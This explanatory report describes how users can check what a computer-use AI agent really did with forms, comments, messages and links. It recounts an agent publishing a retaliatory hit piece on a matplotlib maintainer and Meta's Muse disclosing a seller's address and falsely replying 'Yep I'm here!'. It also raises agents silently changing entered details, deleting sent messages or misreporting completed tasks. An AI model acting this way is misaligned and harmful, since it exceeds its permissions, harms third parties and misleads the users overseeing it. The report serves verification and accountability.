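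How much a reply reveals depends on the owner's settings. Formspark, a similar service, lets owners include a recap of the submitted data, which would show the user a wrong phone number or a garbled request. According to *Sending a confirmation or response email*, Formspree offers automatic replies on only two of its paid plans, and owners must also connect their own domain to include the submitted data. A user who gets no reply may therefore have written to a business on a free plan. Both services send a reply only if the form contains a valid email address in a field with a recognised name.

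The user can also give the agent a reply address that they use only for this message. Many email services deliver mail for an address such as anna+roofer@example.com to anna@example.com, and some let users create separate aliases. Any message to that address almost certainly results from this form, even if the user does not recognise the company name. The user controls this address and can read its mail directly, unlike the relay addresses in Amazon's Buy for Me.

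The lack of a reply at the special address is weak evidence that the form failed, since the roofer may be busy. Mail that does arrive may mean only that the business added the address to a marketing list. Some forms reject addresses with a plus sign, and an agent that gets this error might enter the user's normal address instead without saying so. The user can ask the agent to report the exact address it entered.

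People who want to know in advance how an agent handles contact forms can test it on a form they own. They can add a honeypot, ask the agent to send a message, and check what arrives. As owners, they can compare the agent's report with the service-side record, which they can't do on someone else's form. If a test message doesn't arrive, they can remove the honeypot and try again to see whether it was the cause.

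Such tests can wrongly suggest that a form is failing or that it is working. Netlify's *Troubleshooting tips* warns that Akismet may flag test messages as spam, and recommends using a real email address, writing full sentences and allowing some time between submissions from the same IP address. According to Gaurav Tiwari, the Akismet check in Core Forms exempts administrators and editors, so a logged-in owner may see a message go through that the filter would have stopped from a visitor. In Rubin's case, the Netlify employee's successful test did not reveal the fault because it did not reproduce what Firefox was doing.

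Rare faults also take many tests to detect. If an agent fills in a honeypot once in every 40 runs, 20 test messages would all arrive about 60% of the time. A test on one's own form can't establish what the roofer's settings are or whether the enquiry the agent sent last Tuesday arrived.

For that enquiry, the most direct check is to ask the roofer. The user can call to find out whether anyone has read the message, and the roofer can read back the phone number and the request. An email also leaves a copy in the user's sent folder, and it can repeat the original request in case that got lost. The main drawback is that the user does part of the errand, which may be most of the work if they want quotes from five roofers.

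If the roofer says the enquiry didn't arrive, that is weaker evidence than a confirmation that it did, because the enquiry may be in a spam folder or with a colleague. At a large company, the person who answers the phone may not have access to the form's inbox. It helps to ask within a few weeks, before the spam folder is automatically emptied or the form service deletes its record of the enquiry. But someone who used a form to report their employer anonymously would give up their anonymity by calling to ask whether the report had arrived.

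## Comments, reviews and other posts on third-party sites

Blog comments and product reviews normally appear on public pages, unlike contact form messages, which go to someone's inbox. In principle, this makes posts the easiest of the five classes to check.

The user may not know where the post is, because the agent's report may name only the site. People who post without an account usually can't edit or delete the text. The site may also show a post only to its author, so a user who sees a genuine screenshot of a comment may wrongly think it is public.

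### One comment on a WordPress blog

Suppose a user asks an agent to leave a comment on a neighbourhood WordPress blog asking readers to recommend a roofer. The agent enters a name, an email address and the question, and presses "Post Comment". WordPress may publish the comment at once, hold it until the blog's owner approves it, or file it as spam or trash.

The site owner's settings largely determine which of these happens. WordPress' *Comment moderation* describes an option to hold every comment and another to hold only suspicious ones, such as those with many links. The default link limit is two, according to WordPress' *Managing Spam On A Site*. Owners can also keep two lists of words, names, email addresses and IP addresses. Comments that match the first list are held for review, and those that match the second, called "Disallowed Comment Keys", go straight to the trash. The second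 list can also match the text a browser sends to identify itself to websites. If an agent's browser has a distinctive identifier, an owner who doesn't want automated comments could trash everything the agent posts, including legitimate questions.

If WordPress holds a comment for moderation, the agent sees a preview of it with the notice "Your comment is awaiting moderation." To recognise the comment's author, WordPress adds a code to the web address that opens after posting. The code works for 10 minutes, according to WordPress' developer page *wp_get_unapproved_comment_author_email()*. After that, WordPress looks for a cookie containing the commenter's email address. In *Show the comment / awaiting moderation message even without opt-in*, the WordPress developer pento wrote that people with this cookie should be able to return and see their unmoderated comments. *Changeset 44681* (2019),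 also by pento, added a longer notice telling people without the cookie that they are looking at a preview.

The cookie is stored in the browser that the agent used. If that was a hosted browser, the user won't see the comment when they open the blog in their own browser. If the agent worked in the user's own browser and saved the cookie, the user may keep seeing a comment that no other reader can see, and only the moderation notice indicates that it isn't public.

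A trashed comment is harder to notice because WordPress adds the preview code only to comments awaiting approval, so the user sees neither a preview nor a notice. But the address that opens after posting still ends in the comment's number, for example "#comment-512", because WordPress adds the number before it checks the comment's status. An agent could therefore give the user a direct link to a comment that nobody can see on the page.

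A commenter is unlikely to learn later that a site owner marked their comment as spam or trashed it. In *BLOG comment question*, an old support thread, DesignerBill asked whether WordPress emails people when this happens, and another user answered that it does not. According to GoDaddy's *Set up a comment blocklist in WordPress*, WordPress deletes trashed comments after 30 days, so the owner has about a month to restore one.

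Other publishing systems can work similarly. Drupal's *Using the spam-moderation tool (Akismet)*, a user-written guide, describes a site that checks each new post with Akismet, the spam filter Netlify uses for forms, before publishing it. The guide calls this step "completely invisible".

Sites can also tell authors what happened to their posts. In *Improve Moderation Experience*, Ipstenu proposed that WordPress' own support forums notify authors when the automated spam protection has held a post and tell them that someone will review it. An agent that reads such a notice can pass it on to the user.

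### Posts that look normal only to their author

On the discussion site Reddit, volunteer moderators run each community. For years, when a moderator removed a comment, its author still saw it as normal while logged in, but other readers saw "[removed]" or nothing at all. Reddit has also hidden everything posted by certain accounts, mostly suspected spammers. This practice, known as shadowbanning, has the same purpose as silently discarding form messages.

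Jhaver and colleagues (2019), in *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, estimate that about a fifth of Reddit posts are removed. They surveyed 907 users a few hours after each had a post removed. Of these users, 37% did not understand why, and only 18% agreed that the removal was appropriate. The survey measured reactions, so it doesn't show how many users would have noticed the removal on their own. An agent's user would probably find it harder to notice a removal than these respondents, who had written their posts themselves and knew where to look.

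The review site Yelp uses software to decide which reviews to recommend. It moves the rest to a separate page, linked from the business's listing, and doesn't count them towards the star rating. *Fake It Till You Make It* (Luca and Zervas, 2016) examined more than 300,000 reviews of Boston restaurants and found that Yelp had filtered about 16% of them. If an agent posts a review of the roofer on Yelp, it could appear on either page, and the software may later move it from one to the other, so the user needs to check both before concluding that it is missing.

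| State of the post | What the agent's browser shows | What other readers see |
|---|---|---|
| Published | The post | The post |
| Held for approval, as on WordPress | The post with a notice, as long as the code or cookie works | Nothing |
| Trashed by a filter, as on WordPress | No post and no notice | Nothing |
| Hidden from everyone but the author, as with Reddit comments for years | The post, looking normal | "[removed]" or nothing |
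| Removed after publication | The post at first, and later whatever the site shows authors | The post at first, then nothing |

A screenshot the agent takes right after posting can look the same for a published post and a hidden one. It also can't show whether the site removed the post the next day.

### How to check a post while logged out

To see what other readers see, the user has to look at the page as a stranger would. For that, the agent has to give the user the page's exact address and a phrase from the post that no other post is likely to contain, such as "two cracked slates above the bay window".

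The user then opens the address in a browser that is not signed in to the site and searches the page for the phrase. A private window helps because it leaves out the cookies from normal browsing, but it uses the same internet connection, so the site may still recognise the IP address. A phone on mobile data avoids both problems, unless the user has signed in to the site on it.

On WordPress, anyone who opens the full link to a held comment within 10 minutes of posting can see it, because the temporary code in the link works in any browser. Seeing the comment this way therefore doesn't show that it is public. While developing the feature, WordPress developers discussed the risk that spammers would share such links, and one suggested a one-minute limit. To check whether a comment is public, a user can remove the "unapproved" and "moderation-hash" parts of the link or wait until the code expires.

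If the phrase is missing, the post may still be public. Long discussions often run over several pages, and some sites load older comments only when the reader asks for them. The agent may also have reworded the sentence. Looking for the name the agent used and sorting the comments by date both help.

A single check shows only whether the comment is visible at that moment, so the user should check again after a few days. If the question about roofers is missing on Monday but visible on Thursday, the owner probably approved it in between. If it disappears during that time, someone probably removed it. If it never appears, the user can't tell whether it is still waiting for approval, is in the trash or never reached the blog. The owner can usually find out, because WordPress stores the commenter's name, email address and IP address with each comment, including those held for approval.

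A user who may need evidence later can save a copy of the page in a public web archive, such as the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. The archive's computers fetch the page without the user's cookies and over a different connection, so a copy that contains the comment also shows that it was visible to a logged-out visitor. Because the archive makes and dates the copy, it is more convincing to other people than a screenshot, which is easy to edit. Some sites block archives, and copies often lack comments that a page loads separately. The copy may also outlast the original, which is a problem if the agent included the user's phone number.

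A successful check shows that a text was visible to a stranger at a particular address and time, but it is much weaker evidence of who wrote it. A WordPress comment form normally accepts any name and email address, so a comment signed "Anna Maier" could come from Anna, her agent or a neighbour. If Anna chooses an unusual phrase in advance, tells only her agent, and then finds the phrase on the blog, she has good reason to believe that her agent posted the comment. Other people have less reason to believe it, since they can't tell whether she chose the phrase beforehand or copied it from the page.

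The check also requires knowing the page's address, so it won't find a post the agent never mentioned. A web search for the user's name may find it, but search engines can take days to list a new page and never list many pages at all. If the agent posted under an invented name, the user won't know what to search for.

### The matplotlib case

In February 2026 an AI agent published a blog post attacking a volunteer who had rejected its code. The agent used the name MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. It worked mainly through typed commands, so it was not a computer-use agent in the sense used here. But it left an unusually detailed public record, and the person who ran it later described what they had known.

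Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. The project develops its code on GitHub, where programmers store code and discuss changes to it. The agent proposed a small change there that it said made one operation 36% faster. Shambaugh closed the proposal because the project had reserved the task for human newcomers.

*Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), a post on the agent's blog, lists what the agent did next: it looked through Shambaugh's past contributions, wrote an article accusing him of hypocrisy, published it on its website and linked to it in a comment under the closed proposal. The list ends with "Made it a permanent public record". The first link had the wrong format, so the agent deleted the comment and posted it again with a corrected link. A day later it published an apology.

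#### What the operator knew

The agent's operator came forward anonymously about a week after the attack, and Shambaugh quotes their statement at length in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator called the project a social experiment and said they had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software. They said they had also told it to blog frequently about its work, so that they could read the blog instead of getting messages. When it told them about comments on GitHub, they usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

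The operator said they had neither ordered the attack nor read the article before it went online. They learned of the negative reaction from the agent's messages and replied only that it should act more professionally. The operator's statement includes the line "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the word "not" is probably missing, because the line stands between two denials.

If the statement is true, the operator knew where the agent's posts would appear and had chosen to supervise it through the blog. They could have read the article there as soon as it was online, but they could not have used the blog to stop the article from becoming public.

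#### What the public record showed

Reporters disagreed about whether the article was still online. According to The Register's *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* (2026), it had been taken down, but it was unclear whether the agent, its operator or GitHub had removed it. Mossdorf's *WTF*, a report for the German technology site heise, described it as still accessible. Shambaugh later said that the article had stayed up after the apology, which he took as a sign that the operator was not paying attention.

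The reporters may have looked at different times or different addresses. Besides posting the faulty link, Rathbun had stored the article in two folders for two kinds of website software. A reader who followed a broken link would have got an error page and could easily have concluded that the article was gone. Dated archive copies of each address would help settle the question.

The text also survived on GitHub, which hosted the website's files and keeps a history of changes. The Register found that the entry that added the article was still public. Removing a page from a website built this way does not by itself remove the earlier version from the history.

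The technology site Ars Technica later covered the same affair in an article that attributed invented quotes to Shambaugh, and then withdrew the article. Shambaugh linked to an archived copy, so readers could still see that the site had published the quotes.

GitHub also publishes a lot of data on what each account does and when. Shambaugh used it to reconstruct 59 hours of continuous activity, at regular intervals day and night, with the article appearing about eight hours in. A person could hardly have kept this up by hand, so the pattern is good evidence that software was running the account. It is weaker evidence of who had the idea for the article, because a private instruction to the agent, such as "write a post attacking him", could have left the same public record.

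Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI. Part of his evidence is that the agent's posts were long, quick and full of typical AI phrasing, while the operator's statement had spelling mistakes and a different style of apostrophe. This is fairly strong evidence against a human author, but the posts would have looked similar if the operator had ordered the attack and let the agent write them. Private logs would be needed to tell whether the operator gave that order, and Shambaugh had only the activity on GitHub.

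#### Who could link the agent to a person

The public record gave only an account name, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* lists whoever deployed the agent as unknown. GitHub told The Register that it allows automated accounts if they have a valid email address and the account holder takes responsibility for what the account does. The Register wrote to the Gmail address connected to the account but had received no answer.

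GitHub and Google probably hold more records, such as login times and IP addresses, but an outsider can't look these up. The companies whose AI models the agent used may have had parts of its conversations, but the operator said they had switched between several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. The agent also ran on a separate virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data away from it and their name out of the public record. Only the operator could have connected the records held in all these places.

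Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh had proposed a test for anyone who claimed to run the agent. The person would send him a unique key in a private message and then post the same key on one of the agent's accounts. A match would show that the claimant could post from the account, or get the agent to do so, but not what they knew or ordered on the day of the attack. Similarly, the operator's statement on the agent's blog was good evidence of access to the blog, but Shambaugh noted that its contents could be made up.

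He asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account so that the public record would survive. The account then became inactive.

When an agent posts a comment or review through a user's own account, the page carries the user's name, and other readers will assume that the user wrote it. The user can see what the public sees by viewing the page while logged out. To show that they neither wrote nor approved the text, they would need a record of the instructions they gave the agent.

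## Messages sent through other people's platforms and accounts

A user can check a public comment from a logged-out browser, but only the sender, the recipient and the services that carry it have copies of a private message. When an agent writes the message, the sender's copy may be in an account that the user has never opened.

Suppose Anna asks an agent to find out whether a holiday cottage has a cot. The agent can send the question from her account, from a mailbox belonging to the agent or its vendor, or through a booking site feature that sends it for her.

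| How the agent asks | Sender the host sees | Where the sent copy is | Where a reply goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Anna's own email or platform account | Anna | Anna's sent folder or message history | Anna |
| From a mailbox of the agent or its vendor | The agent's address | The agent's mailbox | The agent's mailbox |
| Through a function of the site, such as an "Ask the host" form | The site, perhaps with Anna's name | The site's systems | A relay address or the address on the form |

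Whether the user can retrieve a sent message depends more on the account it was sent from than on the computer the agent runs on. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Meta's agent Muse runs on a virtual machine in the company's cloud. But users can let Muse send email on their behalf, Fast Company Middle East reports. If Muse writes to the host from Anna's mailbox, her sent folder should contain the message even though the agent never ran on her laptop.

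A platform's own features sometimes leave the user a copy too. Meta (2026) announced in March that Facebook Marketplace could use AI to answer buyers' questions. The seller can presumably open the conversation and see those replies. But if a booking site takes Anna's question without her signing in, it has no account to store the question in, so she may get an email copy or nothing.

### The Meta Muse case

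In September 2026, Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, tried letting Meta's Muse handle his Facebook Marketplace listings. According to *Meta's Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller's home* (Arntz, 2026), he entered his address as the pickup location for a keyboard he was selling and approved automatic replies. Muse then negotiated with a buyer, gave out the address and arranged a visit. The buyer came while Robb was out.

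In *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*, Constantin (2026) describes a screenshot of Muse's summary of the evening. The buyer reached the building around 9:15 pm and sent several messages. At 9:27, Robb's account automatically replied "Yep I'm here!" The buyer left at 9:38 and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse also used Robb's account to apologise to the buyer and suggest a pickup on a different day.

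These times come from Muse, and the Marketplace conversation would be better evidence. Muse sent its messages from Robb's account, so his copy should contain the haggling, the address, the buyer's messages from outside the building, the false reply and the apology. The buyer should have the same messages in his account. Robb wrote that Muse had "told people my address", although the reports describe only one buyer. He could check his other Marketplace conversations to see whether Muse gave the address to anyone else.

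Robb learned of the visit late that night, when Muse told him. He later said Muse had not asked him about the sale until the buyer had shown up. Neither Constantin nor Sataua (2026), in *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*, says when Robb first opened the conversation himself.

David Singleton, who works on Muse at Meta, wrote on X that he had contacted Robb to investigate. He added that when Meta looked into similar reports, it had consistently found that Muse was following direct instructions and had correctly asked for permission. Sood (2026) points out in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that this doesn't explain what happened in Robb's case, and that Robb's screenshots don't prove Muse overstepped a permission. According to Sataua, Meta contacted Robb to talk through what had gone wrong, and he and the buyer made amends.

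The conversation with the buyer can't settle Robb and Meta's disagreement about permissions, because messages written by Muse and by Robb would appear under the same name unless Marketplace labels them. Robb's settings, his chat with Muse and Meta's logs would be better evidence. Techlicious reports that Meta promises a notification before anything sensitive happens and says it keeps a full audit trail of the agent's actions. A second system, Sentinel, reviews every internet request before Muse sends it.

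These safeguards may not have helped if Muse treated Robb's approval of automatic replies as permission to say anything in them, a risk Arntz warns about. Reviewing each request might not have stopped "Yep I'm here!" either, because the message alone doesn't show that Robb was out.

Unlike someone whose contact form message disappears, Robb had a record in his own account, but he did not know he needed to look at it. If he had opened the conversation during the 23 minutes the buyer was waiting, he could have told the buyer the truth.

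Platforms mostly notify users of incoming messages, so a user may get no prompt to check what an agent has sent. Robb could have learned from an alert that a stranger was outside his building, but probably not that the address had been sent from his own account earlier. Alerts can also disappear, because a platform may mark a conversation as read on all of the user's devices once an agent opens it. It is unclear which alerts Robb received.

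Someone who lets an agent answer messages can turn on email notifications as well, since the emails stay in the mailbox after the agent has read the conversation. Arntz also advises users to check how an agent will tell them about the plans it makes, and to meet in a public place if the agent manages a listing.

### The Rob Pike email

On 25 December 2025, Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go, received a thank-you email from an AI agent. The agent belonged to AI Village, a project that gives AI models open-ended goals. According to Gizmodo, that day's goal was to do "random acts of kindness". Pike responded with a furious post on the social network Bluesky.

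*How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the email Pike received, including its header, which lists the sender as "Claude Opus 4.5 Model" with the address claude-opus-4.5@agentvillage.org. Pike had a copy in his inbox, and the agent's mailbox also kept one if it worked in the usual way. He could identify the project from the address, but the header did not include a person's name.

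Senders can fake such a header, so mail providers check a digital signature that many domains add to outgoing email. A valid signature from agentvillage.org would be good evidence that the message came through the project's mail system, but it would not show whether a person had told the agent to write to Pike.

Outsiders could also examine the sender's side in this case, because AI Village publishes a timeline of its agents' work. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, responded publicly to Willison's post.

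An agent working for a private user would probably leave less evidence. Suppose the agent asks the host about the cot from an address that its vendor provides, such as helper-4417@vendor.example. Anna can read the sent message and the host's answer only if the vendor lets her open that mailbox or shows her the messages. The host can't tell from the address whom the agent is working for and may take the message for spam.

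A free email account under an invented name would be worse still, because the host could not even contact a vendor. The Register had a similar problem when it emailed MJ Rathbun's Gmail address and got no reply.

Pike was one of many recipients. AI Village's summary, which It's FOSS quotes, describes hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers and complaints from two of them, Dan Abramov and Guido van Rossum. The agents then switched to designing an opt-in system. The complaints prove that some of the emails arrived. The agents' sent folders could list the other recipients, but they wouldn't show whether a recipient who never answered had ignored the email or whether it had gone to a spam folder.

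### Relay addresses and "share by email" buttons

The relay in Amazon's Buy for Me carries a shop's emails about an order, while classified-ad and booking sites use relay addresses for whole conversations. On Craigslist, an American classifieds site, a seller can choose to show a relay address with the ad. When a buyer writes to it, Craigslist forwards the email to the seller and replaces the buyer's address with another relay address. The seller's reply goes back the same way, so neither side learns the other's address unless someone writes it in a message.

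If Anna's agent emails a relay address from her mailbox, her sent folder keeps a copy. But the address may be a string of random characters, and she may not be able to tell which ad it belongs to, so the agent should also report the ad's web address. If the agent types the message into a form on the site instead, the site creates the email, so Anna's sent folder has no copy.

The recipient may not see exactly what the agent wrote. Relays can remove attachments, and some rental sites hide phone numbers and links until the guest has booked, to stop people from arranging the rental elsewhere. If the agent asked the host to call Anna, the host may see the request without her number. Anna would then be waiting for a call the host can't make, even though the copy in her sent folder includes the number.

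Relays also make it harder to follow up. Some accept mail only from the address they have on file, so they may reject a second message that Anna sends from her work account. Relay addresses can expire after the ad or booking ends.

"Share by email" buttons work in one of two ways. Some sites ask for the friend's address and send the email from their own server. The friend sees the site's address as the sender, and Anna has no copy unless the form offers one. Other buttons, including the one on Constantin's article, open a draft in the visitor's own email program. A reader who sends the draft will normally find it in their sent folder. But clicking the button only creates the draft, and in a hosted browser with no email program set up, it may do nothing. An agent that then reports "I've shared the article" would be wrong.

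### What delivery and read marks mean

Many messaging apps show a message's delivery status. In WhatsApp, one grey tick means the app has sent the message, two grey ticks mean it has reached the recipient's phone or another linked device, and two blue ticks mean the recipient has read it. These ticks come from the messaging service and the recipient's app, so the user can check them in their own app instead of relying on the agent's report.

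A missing mark is harder to interpret. A WhatsApp message may keep a single grey tick for days because the recipient's phone is off or because they have blocked the sender. Two grey ticks may never turn blue because the recipient has switched off read receipts or read the message in a lock-screen notification without opening the chat.

A read mark shows that someone, or possibly an agent, opened the conversation on the recipient's account. Robb's buyer got a reply, which seems like better evidence than a read mark that Robb had seen the conversation, but Robb knew nothing about it.

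Ordinary email gives the sender fewer signs of delivery. A mail server that accepts a message takes responsibility for delivering it or reporting a failure. A bounce message is therefore strong evidence that an email did not arrive, and it usually names the address that failed, which helps to catch typing errors. The lack of a bounce is much weaker evidence of delivery, because the server may put the message in a spam folder or drop it without telling the sender. Bounces go to the account that sent the email, so Anna won't see them if that was the vendor's mailbox.

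Senders can request a read receipt, but the recipient's email program may ignore the request or let the recipient refuse. Marketing emails often contain a tiny image instead, and the sender's server records when a program loads it. Apple's Mail app can load these images in the background even if nobody opens the email, which makes unread messages look read. If a program blocks images, the server records nothing even when the recipient reads the email.

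### Copies the user can keep

If the agent used Anna's own account, she should open the message history instead of asking the agent for a summary. The history will also include any messages the agent sent without being asked, unless it has deleted them. An agent that can send messages can often archive or delete them too, so she should also check the archive and trash folders.

Many platforms let users export their messages. Facebook lets users download their account data, which can include conversations, and WhatsApp can export a single chat as a text file. An export normally covers the whole conversation with dates and times, and Anna keeps it even if the platform later closes her account or the host deletes the listing. It won't contain anything the agent deleted beforehand. Because Anna could have edited the file, she may need the host's copy to convince someone else.

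Notification emails are a useful second copy if they quote the message. Some sites email users the text of each question they send, while others only tell them that a reply has arrived. If the agent has access to Anna's mailbox, it could delete these emails too, so she may prefer to have them sent to an address the agent can't access.

Anna can tell the agent to CC her on emails. Her copy shows the exact text and the host's address as the agent typed it. If the host uses "reply all", she also gets the answer, even if the agent wrote from its own mailbox. Her copy does not prove that the host received the email, because mail systems deliver to each recipient separately. If the agent uses BCC instead, the host cannot see her address, but "reply all" will leave her out.

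The agent may fail to copy the user on a message, so a missing copy doesn't show that the agent sent nothing. Some mail systems can automatically copy every outgoing message to a second address, whether or not the agent adds a CC. Most platform messages have no CC field.

### Why silence proves little

If the host writes "Yes, there's a cot in the back bedroom", the question almost certainly arrived, because the host would be unlikely to mention the cot otherwise. An out-of-office message shows only that a mail system processed the email, and perhaps nobody has read it. Software that answers for the host may also send a specific answer. That would still prove that the question arrived, but Anna might want the host to confirm the cot before she packs.

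Silence has many possible causes, but the longer it lasts, the more likely it is that the question never reached the host. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 900 out of 1,000 such questions reach the host. Of the questions that arrive, hosts answer 70% within two days and 90% within a week. After two days, 270 of the delivered questions are still unanswered, along with the 100 that never arrived, so the probability that an unanswered question reached the host is 270 out of 370, or 73%. After a week, it is 90 out of 190, or 47%.

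That calculation assumes that Anna sees every answer. If one answer in ten goes somewhere she doesn't look, such as the agent's mailbox, she sees only 729 of the 810 answers that hosts send within a week. Of the 271 questions that seem unanswered to her after a week, 171 (63%) reached the host. Before she concludes that a question got lost, she should therefore check her spam folder and ask the agent which address or account it wrote from.

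Anna can then write to the host herself and ask whether the earlier message arrived and what it said. She might learn that the agent added something, such as an offer to pay more or a promise to arrive by noon. If the agent used a relay, the booking site may be the only way to reach the host. In that case, she can send the new question from her own account on the site, so that she has a copy of at least this message.

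## Requests made without logging in: sign-ups, unsubscribe links and votes

Sign-ups, unsubscribe links, online polls and event registrations often work without a login, so the server can act on a request without knowing who sent it.

Suppose Anna asks her agent to vote for "Otto" in a zoo's online poll to name a baby otter. The zoo's server adds one to Otto's count. It probably also writes a line in its access log recording the time, the sender's IP address, the web address requested and the browser's description of itself. The line does not contain Anna's name. If the agent used a hosted browser, the IP address belongs to the vendor or its hosting company, and many other customers may share it. Zoo staff probably couldn't find Anna's vote even if they tried to help her.

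Anna can open the poll herself, but the page may mislead her. If Otto's count has risen from 412 to 413, the new vote could be anyone's. Many polls use a cookie to stop people from voting twice, and this cookie is in the agent's browser. Anna's own browser may still show the "Vote" button, and if she presses it she may vote a second time. Other polls accept one vote per IP address, so the site may ignore the agent's vote if another customer of the same vendor has already voted from that address.

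### Pages that act when someone opens them

Browsers normally use two types of HTTP request, or methods: GET to fetch a page and POST to submit a form. RFC 9110, the HTTP standard, calls a method "safe" if it is essentially read-only, meaning that the sender neither asks for nor expects a change on the server. GET is safe, while POST is not. GET still counts as safe if the server logs the request, because the visitor did not ask for the log entry.

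HTTP's distinction between safe request methods, such as GET, and unsafe ones lets search engines and other programs fetch pages automatically without causing harm, but only if website owners respect it. The HTTP standard gives the example of a web address containing "page?do=delete". If fetching this address deletes something, the owner must block the deletion for GET requests, though HTTP has no way to enforce this.

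Some links take effect as soon as they are opened. Suppose a newsletter contains a link that unsubscribes the reader when a browser fetches it. Anna asks her agent to summarise the newsletter and see where its links lead, and the agent unsubscribes her by opening this one. Because the agent did not fill in a form or press a button, a safeguard that asks for approval before each submission might not have stopped it. An agent could similarly decline an invitation by opening the "No" link to find out more about the event. An agent's page requests can also send the user's data to outside servers without the user seeing it.

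Email security software causes similar accidents. Levine and Herkula (2017) explain in *Signaling One-Click Functionality for List Email Headers* that anti-spam programs often fetch every web address in a message's header, which can unsubscribe the recipient. The newsletter's sender has no mechanical way to tell such a request from one made by a person. So if Anna finds she is no longer subscribed, her agent is only one possible cause.

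Many senders prevent these accidents with a page that asks the visitor to press a button. A computer-use agent can press this button, although Levine and Herkula assumed, reasonably in 2017, that only a person would respond to the page.

### Which requests are harmless to repeat

RFC 9110 calls a method "idempotent" if sending the same request several times is meant to have the same effect on the server as sending it once. All safe methods are idempotent. PUT, which replaces whatever the server stores at an address, and DELETE are also idempotent. POST is not idempotent in general, although a website can make particular POST requests idempotent.

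| Request | Intended change | Effect of sending it twice |
|---|---|---|
| Opening an event's web page | None | Same as once |
| Unsubscribing from a newsletter | Removes an address | Same as once |
| Signing up for a newsletter | Adds an address | Usually the same as once, perhaps with a second confirmation email |
| Voting in a poll | Adds a vote | Two votes, unless the site recognises the repeat |
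| Registering for an event | Reserves a place | Two places, unless the site recognises the repeat |

An agent that isn't sure an unsubscribe request worked can send it again, but repeating a vote or a registration may do something the user didn't want.

### Unsubscribing with one click

CSA's *One-Click List-Unsubscribe Header* (2017), a guide for companies that send bulk email, points out that requiring an extra step on a web page, such as pressing a button, breaks the unsubscribe buttons built into mail programs. A mail program can't be expected to find the right button on each sender's page.

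RFC 8058, a standard by Levine and Herkula, lets the server tell a user's unsubscribe request apart from an automatic fetch by security software. The sender adds two lines to the newsletter's header. One contains a web address with a code identifying the recipient and the list, and the other indicates that the address accepts one-click requests. When the user presses "Unsubscribe", the mail program sends a short POST request to that address. Security software that only fetches the address sends a GET request.

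The request must not include cookies or login details. The server relies on the code in the address and, as Levine and Herkula note, generally can't tell where the request came from. Anyone with a copy of the message can unsubscribe its recipient. If Anna forwards the newsletter with its full header to a friend, the friend's agent could take her off the list.

If Anna's agent presses "Unsubscribe" in her webmail, the mail provider's servers may send the POST request. In that case, the agent's browser never contacts the newsletter's server, and a notice such as "You have unsubscribed" may mean only that the provider has sent the request. The standard does not require the newsletter's sender to email a confirmation.

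Anna's main check is whether the newsletter stops. If it normally arrives in nine weeks out of ten, and each miss is independent of the others, three weeks without it would happen by chance once in 1,000 times. But a summer break could cause the same gap, and a newsletter that appears twice a year would take much longer to check. One more issue soon afterwards doesn't prove that the request failed, because US law gives senders of commercial email 10 business days to stop.

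Anna should also check her spam folder. Some mail systems combine unsubscribing with reporting a message as junk, so the newsletter may still be arriving there. If it still arrives in her inbox, the sender may have several lists, and a one-click request covers only the list identified in the address. Since unsubscribing twice does no harm, she can open an old issue and repeat the request herself.

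### Signing up with double opt-in

Many newsletters use double opt-in for new subscribers. When someone enters an email address on the website, the server emails a confirmation link to that address and adds the address to the list only after someone uses the link. This keeps people from signing up strangers and gives the sender some evidence that the owner of the mailbox agreed.

A confirmation email also gives Anna a dated record that doesn't come from her agent. If she asks the agent to sign her up for a museum's newsletter and the email arrives, she knows that the server received the request and that the agent entered the right address. She can keep the email in her own mailbox. She gets no such record from a sign-up form that adds her address immediately and sends nothing until the next issue.

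But the confirmation email records only a request. Anna is not subscribed until someone opens the link, even if the website displayed "Thank you for signing up" and the agent reported that it had finished. If an agent with access to her mailbox opens the link itself, the museum records the agent's action as her consent.

Confirmation links can also break the rule about safe methods. If fetching the link confirms the subscription, security software that checks the links in incoming mail may complete a sign-up that Anna has not seen. A page with a "Confirm" button prevents this for the same reason it prevents accidental unsubscribing.

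A confirmation email may be missing for the usual reasons, such as a mistyped address or a spam filter, but also because the site doesn't use double opt-in or Anna was already on the list. Signing up again is usually a harmless way to find out, because most lists store each address only once.

### When the server's reply gets lost

An agent has a harder decision when repeating a request could cause harm. Suppose it fills in a workshop registration form for Anna and presses "Register", but the connection drops and the browser shows an error page. The request may never have reached the server, the server may still be processing it, or the server may have registered Anna and then failed to deliver its reply.

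Retrying is the right response to many web errors, such as a page that fails to load. *WAREX* (2025), a test of web agents under network and server failures, treats refreshing the page and retrying as constructive. But when the server may already have processed a form, retrying could submit it a second time, which *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calls "a duplication".

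Suppose agents submit 1,000 event registrations and get a normal reply to 980 of them. They get no reply to the other 20. The server processed 10 of these and never received the other 10. Assume that every retry reaches the server and gets a reply.

| What the agents do after a lost reply | Registered once | Registered twice | Not registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always retry | 990 | 10 | 0 |
| Never retry | 990 | 0 | 10 |
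| Retry with a key that the server recognises | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The first two policies produce the same number of errors. Mixing them does not help, because the agents can't tell which registrations went through. If they retry a randomly chosen half of the 20, they can expect 5 duplicates and 5 missing registrations.

Whether an agent should retry depends on the probability *p* that the server processed the request, and on how much harm a duplicate registration would do compared with a missing one. Retrying does less harm on average if *p* times the harm of a duplicate is smaller than (1 − *p*) times the harm of a missing registration. In the example, *p* is 50%, so an agent should retry if a duplicate would do less harm. This is probably true of a free webinar with unlimited places, but perhaps not of a workshop that charges €40. If the server had processed 15 of the 20 requests, *p* would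 be 75%, and retrying would make sense only if a duplicate did less than a third as much harm as a missing registration.

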